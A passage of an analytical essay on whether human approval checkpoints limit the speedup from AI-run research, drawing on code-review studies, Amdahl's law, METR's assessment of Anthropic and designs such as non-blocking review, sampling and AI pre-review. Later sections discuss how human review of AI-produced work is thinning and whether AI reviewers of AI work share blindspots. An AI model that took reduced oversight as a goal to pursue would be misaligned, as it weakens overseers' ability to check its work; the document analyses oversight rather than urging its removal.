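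Users may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, a problem that faster review wouldn't fix. The data leave out most software that companies build for their own use, such as an AI laboratory's research code.

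### A company that kept merging

When pull requests doubled at one company and reviewers couldn't keep up, unmerged work mostly didn't pile up, contrary to what one would expect from a simple bottleneck.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company that pays for AI coding tools without limits on use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, it compares each developer's monthly output before and after they began using the tools, and uses colleagues whose AI use did not change at the time to account for company-wide trends.

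Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this rise. The main estimate of its effect on an individual developer is a 1.46x increase, and the rest reflects company-wide changes. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, because the company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

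The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the shared code, fell only from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. With three times as many requests, that means nearly three times as many merges. If the reviewers had been working at capacity and every change had still needed the same review, merges could have grown by at most 1.5x, and more than half of the new volume would have been left waiting.

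A steady merge rate doesn't rule out a queue, because a change that waits two weeks still counts as merged. He and colleagues tracked the 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests, counted from the first commit. It rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 even as volume kept growing. For pull requests on which a person had written a comment, the same measure started at about 63 hours, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Careful review was still slower than at the start, and the company's overall time improved because fewer changes went through that review.

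The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what the reviewers did:

- The number of pull requests with a person's written comment grew about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in the number of reviewers.
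- The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Careful review therefore behaved like a resource with a fixed capacity. Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, and the additional changes were approved without comment or went through without human review. In terms of the checkpoint budget, the company reached its speed target by cutting the number of real checkpoints, and delays at the remaining ones still grew somewhat.

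A serious problem for the claim that human reviewers will limit AI's speed is that they do so only while their approval is compulsory. When a laboratory can exempt work from review, a queue creates pressure to exempt more of it, and the output figures may then show no bottleneck. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the speedup but not the change in who was checking the code.

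The exemptions did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't show up in these measures, which also provide little information about how hard the code will be to maintain. They treat the company's productivity gains as an upper bound on what other companies could expect, because it was unusually keen on AI and had many new code repositories.

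They also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human response and then took about 20% longer to finish. They got slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. This comparison can't measure the queue as a whole, because a backlog that slowed every request in a given month would cancel out. But like the Harvard figures, it suggests that AI-written changes take more of a reviewer's attention.

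Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that other developers may also turn to AI for review as the number of pull requests rises. Most kept a person involved, and 79% of survey respondents used AI to help them understand a pull request or guide their review. Only 13% used it to decide which pull requests to review first, even though reordering the queue is one of the easier ways to keep urgent work from waiting.

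### From code to research

Of the five checkpoints in the sycophancy project, only the merge is code review. The studies of software suggest how queues would behave at the other four, but they probably underestimate how long the delays would be.

Research takes longer to judge than code. Before a reviewer opens a pull request, automated tests can show whether the program still runs and gives the expected answers to known cases. In the sycophancy project, a test could confirm that the code removes the ratings it should, but not that the agents chose a fair comparison. To judge that, the reviewer may have to read the logs or ask for another experiment.

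Longer reviews lengthen the queue in proportion. The formula for the mean delay can also be written this way:

mean delay = working time / (1 − share of time busy)

When a reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average delay is ten times as long as the review itself, for any kind of work. A code change that takes half an hour to review is delayed five hours on average, and a research result that takes two days to check properly is delayed 20 days. A laboratory that wants its research checked quickly must therefore leave its reviewers idle more of the time than a software company would, which is expensive when the reviewers are its best scientists.

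Scientists who review AI research are harder to replace than engineers who review code. Many engineers on a team can approve a routine change, so a software company can have them share a queue. In a laboratory, perhaps two people know enough about a new training method to judge a claim about it, and one of them may be away.

The software studies also describe work that someone may have read before the official review, because the developer who gives an agent a task often reads the result before submitting it. In AI-run research, agents may design the experiment, run it and write it up before any person sees it. The reviewer then has to work out what the agents did as well as decide whether it is right.

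A research laboratory may have far fewer requests to review if it approves a few plans and results instead of thousands of small changes. How much this helps depends on whether a person can judge the larger piece of work faster than all its parts separately. That is plausible for a clear experiment that produces one number, but doubtful for a long chain of analysis in which any step could be wrong.

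The software company's solution would also be riskier in research. Developers can often undo a bad code change once something breaks, but a false research result may not break anything. Other projects can build on it for weeks, and the mistake may be noticed only when somebody tries to repeat the original experiment.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people review AI-run research, but there is some evidence on how much of the code behind AI research people still review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses code review as a stand-in for human attention in public repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. The true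 share is probably higher, because much AI use leaves no trace.

People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so their heavy use of agents can explain at most part of the difference between them and everyone else.

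## Other slow steps and the speedups measured so far

The checkpoint budget also assumes that agents speed up everything except the approvals, which is rarely true in AI research. A training run can take weeks no matter how quickly an agent writes the code, chips are scarce, and some work can't begin until other work has finished. Checkpoints can cancel only the speedup that remains after these delays, so a laboratory that spends most of its time on training has less speedup to lose.

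Suppose that 10 of the 100 days in the running example are training runs that nobody can shorten. The agents do the other 90 days' work 50 times faster, in 1.8 days, so without checkpoints the project takes 11.8 days and the speedup is 8.5x. Eight one-day approvals bring it to 19.8 days and 5.1x. They cost the project about 40% of its speedup, whereas they cost 80% when there were no training runs. With more training, the loss shrinks further:

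| Days of training that nobody can shorten | Speedup without checkpoints | Speedup with eight checkpoints | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50x | 10x | 80% |
| 10 | 8.5x | 5.1x | 40% |
| 30 | 3.2x | 2.5x | 20% |
| 50 | 2.0x | 1.7x | 14% |
| 90 | 1.1x | 1.0x | 8% |

The approvals add eight days in every row. They look cheap at the bottom of the table only because the project is slow anyway.

To include training in the budget, call its length R days. The agents' share of the work is then W − R days, and the number of checkpoints that a target speedup S allows is:

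n ≤ (W/S − R − (W − R)/k) / h

If training takes ten days, a 10x speedup target leaves no time for checkpoints, because even infinitely fast agents would only just reach it. A 5x target leaves time for eight checkpoints. A laboratory that wants to know how many approvals fit within its target should therefore first work out the maximum speedup its training runs allow.

The 5.1x speedup also applies only if nobody reviews anything while a model is training. If reviewers could do half of their eight days' work during the runs, the project would take 15.8 days, a 6.3x speedup. The checkpoints would add no time if reviewers could do all of their work then, but that isn't realistic because a run has to be approved before it starts.

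### Training time, chips and work that cannot be split

More chips don't necessarily shorten a training run. Some of a run's computations must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs something like faster chips to shorten each one.

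A shortage of chips, by contrast, limits how many experiments can run at once. If agents propose 50 times as many experiments and the number of chips stays the same, most proposals wait in a queue, much as they would with too few reviewers. The laboratory then benefits from faster agents only if they propose better experiments or find ways to run them with less computation.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, is mainly concerned with how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Standard economic models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. He thinks this is implausible because two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery, whereas a second factory making the same robot doubles the number of robots. Also, no number of today's engineers could double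 a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

He therefore adds a quantity to the models, which he calls "parallelization technology": the tools for dividing research among many workers, coordinating them and putting the results together. Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is one of his examples. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the ability to use it all at once. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast that ability improves:

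- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right, including those that predict an explosion in AI capabilities.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

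AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs immediately. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says hardly anyone has studied how far research can be split, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem to see when adding more only repeats work.

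By his argument, a laboratory can gain only a limited amount by adding agents. Adding them doesn't shorten approvals either. If a thousand agents need the same human decision before they can continue, and it won't be made until morning, they all have to wait.

### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. They estimated that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of research by 5 and a superhuman AI researcher by 25, with two later milestones raising the multiplier to 250 and then 2,000.

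One critic objected that accepting these numbers meant betting against Amdahl's law. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but helps little with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

A defender of the forecast replied that the milestones already cover the weakest skill. A superhuman coder has to beat human engineers at every engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise slow the rest. One of the forecasters qualified this slightly, saying that the AI researcher could be worse than people at a few activities as long as it did the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster. If AI is only as good as people at the last ten activities but does them 30 times faster, the critic's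 limit rises from 100x to 3,000x.

The critic largely accepted this and moved the objection to an earlier stage, when AI may for some time be so poor at certain activities that running it faster is useless. If many agents chose experiments very quickly but badly, people would still have to choose the experiments. On this view, the forecast's gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher is too short.

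The reply about the weakest skill doesn't work for checkpoints. A laboratory may require a person's approval even when its AI is better than the person at every part of the research, so the delay doesn't depend on the AI's abilities. Eight one-day approvals would reduce a 25x speedup of the 100-day project to 8.3x and a 2,000x speedup to 12x, removing nearly all of the difference between two of the scenario's most distant milestones. Anyone who expects the larger multipliers in practice must also expect laboratories to remove most of their blocking checkpoints or find a way to keep working while approvals are pending.

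### Slow companies and fast ones

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate the value of automated research without listing every bottleneck. He compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

The ordinary company resembles a future leading AI developer. The slow company has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and no one above median ability. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company would need at most about a tenth of its time to match everything the slow one achieved. The automated company has 50 times as many workers as the ordinary one, all of them world-class and working 50 times faster. The step from the ordinary company to the automated one is similar to the step from the slow company to the ordinary one, but with a larger increase in staff. Greenblatt concludes that it should bring a speedup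 of at least roughly 10x, and his best guess is 20x.

The comparison is aimed at people who think automation would do little because computing power is the real limit. They would presumably agree that the slow company is severely hampered. They then have to explain why working faster would help so little when slower work does so much harm, and why the benefit of extra speed happens to run out at exactly the speed of today's human researchers.

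Part of the answer may be that companies have arranged their work around the present ratio of people to chips. The slow company couldn't finish a normal large training run in its allotted week. If it had always had that limit, it would have developed shorter runs and automated more of its experiments long ago. The gap between it and the ordinary company would then be smaller, though nobody knows by how much. A smaller gap weakens the case for a 10x gain in the other direction.

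Even Greenblatt's 20x is well below the 50x of the individual workers, because the chips are no faster. Approvals could still cancel much of that speedup. At 20x, the 100-day project would take five days, but eight one-day approvals would extend it to 13 days and reduce the speedup to 7.7x.

A broader objection to using Amdahl's law here is that plentiful fast work can partly replace scarce slow work. Agents with time to spare can plan experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. If there is a good way to test answers, they can also make up for weak judgment by trying many and keeping one that works. Greenblatt points out that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which makes it unlikely that research only works with a narrow ratio of chips to people. But the industry had over a decade to adjust to that growth, and automation could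 change the ratio much faster.

This kind of substitution makes checkpoints matter more. If careful planning cut the training in the running example from ten days to five, the project would reach 14x without checkpoints but only 6.7x with eight, a loss of 54% instead of 40%. Agents can similarly shorten reviewers' reading by running extra tests and preparing the evidence, but they can't shorten the wait for a reviewer who is away for the weekend.

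### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, arguments about the speed of automated research were based almost entirely on forecasts and companies' own claims. The best outside measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and studies their risks.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's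 work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

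The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

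The result depends a good deal on the method, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). It guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Interviewees told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The doubling therefore applies to research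 that people still do with AI's help, an earlier stage than research run by AI.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the decision. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help others go faster. The 1.9x figure has a published method and range, but the public mostly has to trust METR on the 80% figure.

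Anthropic's own earlier estimates lend some support to the doubling. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of its indicators. These figures are not independent confirmations, since they rely on the same company's data, but they make it less likely that the doubling is an accident of METR's method.

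### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, those using its most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

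The difference between the 12x speedup for people and the 2x speedup for the company has several possible explanations. Human review is one, and Anthropic reported in June that code review had become a bottleneck, but some of the others have better evidence.

The 12x figure may be wrong. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not a speedup of the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research raised similar doubts about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, including what exactly people were asked and how long they spent answering.

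People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 coding tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, while the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% has little bearing on Anthropic in 2026. But people might well still misjudge how much AI helps them, because that error comes from them rather than the tools.

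The real individual gain could still be above 2x. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Kwa says others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

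Employees may also be producing more work that matters less. AI changes what people choose to do, as a contributor to a discussion on Redwood Research's blog points out, and many measures of productivity don't account for this. An engineer who asks agents for a dozen charts that nobody would have bothered to draw before can accurately report much higher output, even though the next model arrives no sooner. Similarly, in the software studies, a huge increase in code led to a small increase in releases.

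Computing power could explain part of the gap without any change in how people work. Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies train with more computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that each accounted for half of the progress before October 2025. METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute, so the half from computing power would continue at its old pace. A company that tripled its research output would then see its models improve only twice as fast.

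Human review remains a plausible part of the explanation, but METR's public findings don't isolate its effect. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in this conclusion and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. The finding doesn't mention human approval, so it isn't evidence that approvals are quick.

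Inflated answers and extra work of little value probably account for much of the gap. The evidence for both is fairly direct, and both could create a gap even if no work had to wait for anyone.

### How often agents still need people

OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, a figure that comes closer to measuring people's involvement. However, an intervention can be a correction of an agent's mistake rather than an approval, and a laboratory can't remove the need for corrections by changing its rules.

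The effect on speed depends on how long the agent waits for the person. The running example can be treated as a chain of 100 such tasks, half of which need one intervention. If help arrives within an hour, the 50 interventions add about two days and the project reaches a 24x speedup. If each wait lasts three hours, the speedup is 12x, and if each lasts a day, it is 1.9x. OpenAI reported the share of tasks that needed help but not how long the agent waited. That share also leaves out failed tasks, on which people may have spent even more time.

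Better benchmark scores don't guarantee that agents will need less help with real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts overstate how long agents can work on real research tasks, because benchmarks favour clear-cut problems with answers that a program can mark. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The same problem affects METR's doubling, which concerns well-specified tasks. If Anthropic's models improved less on messy work, the gap between the polls and real progress is wider than it looks.

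In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings for this measure, called the R&D Automation Index, and Claude still does this work under human supervision.

By Amdahl's law, if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would go only roughly 1.35 times faster. So if METR's doubling is about right, most of it must come from AI helping with work that people lead, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR. This reasoning assumes that the 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time, which the index doesn't establish.

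Thezvi cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. The index measures who leads the work, without counting delays, so it could be close to 100% even if every project waited a day for each approval.

### The human share of the delay

Amdahl's law can also be used to calculate the serial fraction that would produce a measured speedup. If AI really made people's work 12 times faster and research as a whole went twice as fast, about 45% of the original time must have stayed at its old speed. If the overall speedup were instead in METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, the fraction would be between 75% and 27%.

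Those percentages cover approvals and every other step that AI doesn't speed up, such as training runs, meetings and waiting for chips. They also depend heavily on the polls. The fraction falls to 25% if the true individual gain is 3x, and to zero if it is 2x. The published figures are therefore compatible with human approval causing anywhere from none to almost half of the original delay.

We also can't tell from these measurements how much approvals will matter later. At Anthropic, people are still involved in most of the work as it happens, so a separate approval at the end may add little time. Once agents do the work alone at 50 times human speed, the same approval can take longer than everything before it. A small share of time spent on human checkpoints today would therefore be weak evidence that the share will stay small.

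To measure the share directly, a laboratory would need to record when an agent asked for a decision, when it got one, and whether work stopped in between. Software companies' tools already record the first two for code. Recording whether work stopped is harder, because an agent waiting for one answer may have other work to do.

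## Letting work continue while people review it

The checkpoint formula also assumes that all work stops during each review. Agents can save time by continuing to work, but how much depends on which steps need the reviewer's answer.

### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets how soon a project can end. Suppose that the agents on the sycophancy project need a trained model and a set of test questions before they can evaluate their method:

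```
write the filter (¼ day) → train the model (3 days) ─────────┐

├→ evaluate (¼ day)
write the questions (¼ day) → a person approves them (1 day) ┘
```

The model takes 3¼ days and the approved questions take 1¼, so the evaluation ends after 3½ days. Approving the questions isn't on the critical path, so the reviewer could leave them over a weekend without delaying the project. If a person had to approve the filter before training began, that one-day approval would be on the critical path, and the project would take 4½ days. The n in the checkpoint formula should therefore count only the checkpoints on the critical path.

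As agents get faster, a checkpoint that adds no delay today can become the main delay, even if the rules stay the same. If the agents found a way to train the model in half a day, the questions would become the slower branch, and approving them would take up one day of a project that lasts a day and a half.

### Carrying on before the answer

Suppose the agents in the running example do their two days of work in eight stages of a quarter of a day each, and keep working while a person reviews each finished stage. Each review takes one day, and there are enough reviewers to start every review on time. The agents finish the eighth stage at the end of day 2 and its review ends on day 3, for a speedup of 33x. If the agents had to wait for each review before continuing, the project would take ten days.

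Only the last review adds time, so the number of checkpoints hardly matters any more. The number of rejections does. By the time a reviewer rejects a stage, the agents have spent a day building on it. They discard that work and redo the stage, which puts them 1.25 days behind. If one review in ten ends in rejection, eight reviews produce 0.8 rejections on average and cost the project one day. It then takes about 4 days, a speedup of 25x. (Reviewers may reject some of the repeated stages too, which makes it 4.1 days.)

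With blocking checkpoints, a rejection also adds 1.25 days, a quarter of a day to redo the stage and a day to review it again. The project takes about 11 days, a 9x speedup. Non-blocking review therefore saves seven days whatever the rejection rate, but that is a smaller share of the total time in a project with many rejections. If reviewers rejected half of what they read, the project would take 13 days instead of 20, and the speedup would be 7.7x instead of 5x. With non-blocking review, a speedup target limits the number of rejections instead of the number of checkpoints. At a target of 10x, this project has time for five rejections.

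Letting work continue during review saves time but wastes more computing power when a reviewer rejects a stage. A rejection at a non-blocking checkpoint in the first half of the project wastes five stages, more than half of the work the agents were supposed to do, compared with one stage at a blocking checkpoint. The approach also requires several reviews to run at once. If a single reviewer spent a full day reading each stage, the project would take 8¼ days, a 12x speedup.

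Agents can keep some of what they learned from rejected work. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system for long tasks in which an AI reviewer periodically decides whether an agent should continue or return to an earlier state. Returning undoes the agent's decisions but keeps a record of what the failed attempt established about its environment. After a reviewer rejected their plan, the sycophancy agents could still remember which training settings crash. The drawback is that mistaken beliefs also survive, and the reviewer's instructions include a warning that going back can't correct them.

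Open-source programmers used non-blocking review long before they had AI agents. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) examined the review policies of 25 projects and the archives of six in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*. Most changes had to pass review before entering the shared code, but some projects let trusted developers add theirs first. The core developers were expected to read every such change afterwards, and any of them could veto it and have it removed. One developer feared that this would turn into "commit-then-whatever". However, in three of the four projects where Rigby and colleagues measured it, the number of these later reviews rose roughly in step with the number of changes.

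In those three projects, 6% to 8% of changes drew a reply, which by custom meant that someone had spotted a possible problem. That makes a rejection rate of one in ten look reasonable for experienced people making small changes. That rate may be too low for agents, since *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding that only 44% of the code produced by agents survived into commits.

Not all software companies have adopted non-blocking review, perhaps because it saves human teams only a small share of their time. Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, simulated both kinds of review in human teams and found many situations in which the choice made no practical difference. At human speed, non-blocking review would shorten the running example from 108 days to 101, which a team might not notice, whereas for agents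 it would shorten the example from ten days to three.

### Steps that can't be undone

Letting work continue during review depends on being able to undo a rejected step. Agents can delete the result of an analysis and run it again, but they can't easily take back a message sent to someone outside the laboratory.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed letting language models act first and having people check the outcome, because an outcome is often easier to judge than the code that would produce it. Their design relies on an undo function. Saving the state of a system after every action would take a lot of memory and computing, so they suggest grouping actions and saving the state between groups. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, they limit the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an assistant read a user's email but not send any.

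A flawed result that has already been used to train a model falls somewhere in between. The laboratory can delete the model and repeat the whole training run. But if the model has labelled data or written code for other projects, someone also has to trace everything that work affected. If agents work 50 times faster than people, a one-day delay in review gives them time to do 50 days' worth of human work based on the mistake.

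It can also be hard to undo the effect of what an agent has seen. If the physics agents of Moreno and colleagues looked at the full data before a person approved the method, and the person then rejected the method, the laboratory would have to give the analysis to new agents and make sure the code and notes didn't reveal the result to them.

These are the places for blocking checkpoints. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule: an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly lets routine work proceed within declared limits, while the software that coordinates the agents can call for a review if costs build up or behaviour looks unusual. (The *Guide* also recommends "async approval", which sounds non-blocking but isn't. The agent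 notifies a person by email or Slack, then pauses until the answer comes.)

A laboratory can combine the two kinds of checkpoint. The agents keep working during review in an isolated copy of the code and data, and nothing leaves that copy until a person has approved every stage. In the running example, this final blocking checkpoint adds no time because the project already waits until day 3 for its last review. It would prevent work from a rejected stage from spreading to other projects, but only if the isolation works.

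### Reading a sample, or several stages at once

Laboratories can also save time by having people review less of the work. Suppose a reviewer picks one of the running example's eight stages at random, and the agents wait a day for that review only. The project takes three days, the same as with non-blocking review of every stage, and the reviewer reads an eighth as much. But if one stage contains a serious mistake, there is a seven-in-eight chance that nobody reviews that stage.

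Random samples work better for large numbers of similar items. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake in 1% of its code changes, a reviewer who reads 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the reviewer recognises it. The laboratory can then look for the other cases. Sampling helps to estimate how often agents go wrong and to find habitual errors, but it is a poor way to stop a single disastrous change. It makes sense to read more of the work that could do the most damage. People at Anthropic review a risk-weighted sample of the code that AI has approved, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer.

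When people review stages in batches, they still read everything, but the agents wait less often. If the agents stop after every four stages instead of every one, and a reviewer gets through all four in one day, the running example needs only two waits and takes 4 days, a 25x speedup. However, the agents do more work before anyone sees a mistake. If reviewers reject one stage in ten, about a third of the batches contain at least one bad stage, and the agents must redo everything in the batch from that stage on. The project then takes about 5.4 days, an 18x speedup, which is slower than non-blocking review but twice the speedup of stopping eight times.

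Reviewing work in batches saves less time when the reviewer is overloaded than when the delay comes from nights and weekends. However, a reviewer who sees the plan, code and result together may find inconsistencies that aren't visible in any one of them.

### Having AI read first

In AI pre-review, an AI system checks the work for errors before a person reads it and points out the parts that need attention. This can shorten the delay by much more than the reading time it saves. If pre-review halves the reading for the reviewer in the queue model who receives nine requests a day, the average delay falls from one day to about two hours. With eight blocking checkpoints, the speedup in the running example would then be 37x instead of 10x. The gain shrinks if the number of requests grows. If it doubles to 18 a day, the delay rises to half a day and the speedup falls to 17x.

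The best-known evidence that AI can find what people miss comes from Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it merges. When Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, it found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The AI flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

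All the bugs in the retrospective analysis had got past whatever checks were in place at the time. The finding is therefore good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to those checks, but not for replacing people with one. Suppose people catch 80 of every 100 bugs. An AI reviewer that finds a third of the remaining 20 raises the total to about 87, but we don't know how many of the original 80 it would have found alone. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms, which take up people's time.

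Pre-review has already begun to replace human review. Anthropic uses several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", Clinton writes. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%, partly because the AI reviewers must now write a proof that each problem they report is real. At the planning stage, teams may approve their own projects if Claude considers the security risk low enough. Work that only an AI system has approved hasn't passed a human checkpoint, so Anthropic has responded to its review bottleneck partly by having fewer checkpoints.

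Meta has done this on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that scores how likely each code change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the lower-risk changes and accepts one only if it is confident that everything in it falls into listed safe categories, such as removing unused code. Software merges the changes that pass and sends the riskier ones to people. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

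Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. This doesn't show that the AI reviews better than people do. RADAR picks the safest changes, so they should cause fewer incidents even if nobody reads them. Median review time was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes, and the same selection may explain part of that, since safe changes are probably quicker to review. (Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell "by over 330%", which can't be literally true of a reduction.)

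Pre-review that keeps the person involved may speed up checking without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to check a web-browsing agent's answers so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The result is only suggestive with so few people, but a laboratory that uses summaries to speed up its reviewers should check that they still find as many errors.

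### Who checks the reviewer?

*Beyond Code Generation* asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. A person could provide some by reading every line, but human review would then become the bottleneck again.

Clinton's claim that Anthropic's separate reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots" seems too strong if they all run on versions of Claude. Different instructions and background information make them look for different things, but if the underlying model can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, more copies of it probably won't help. Trammell raised the same problem about large teams of identical AI researchers. Ordinary software tests and programs that scan code for known errors are more independent, since they don't rely on a language model's judgment. In research, the closest equivalent might be rerunning an experiment on new data.

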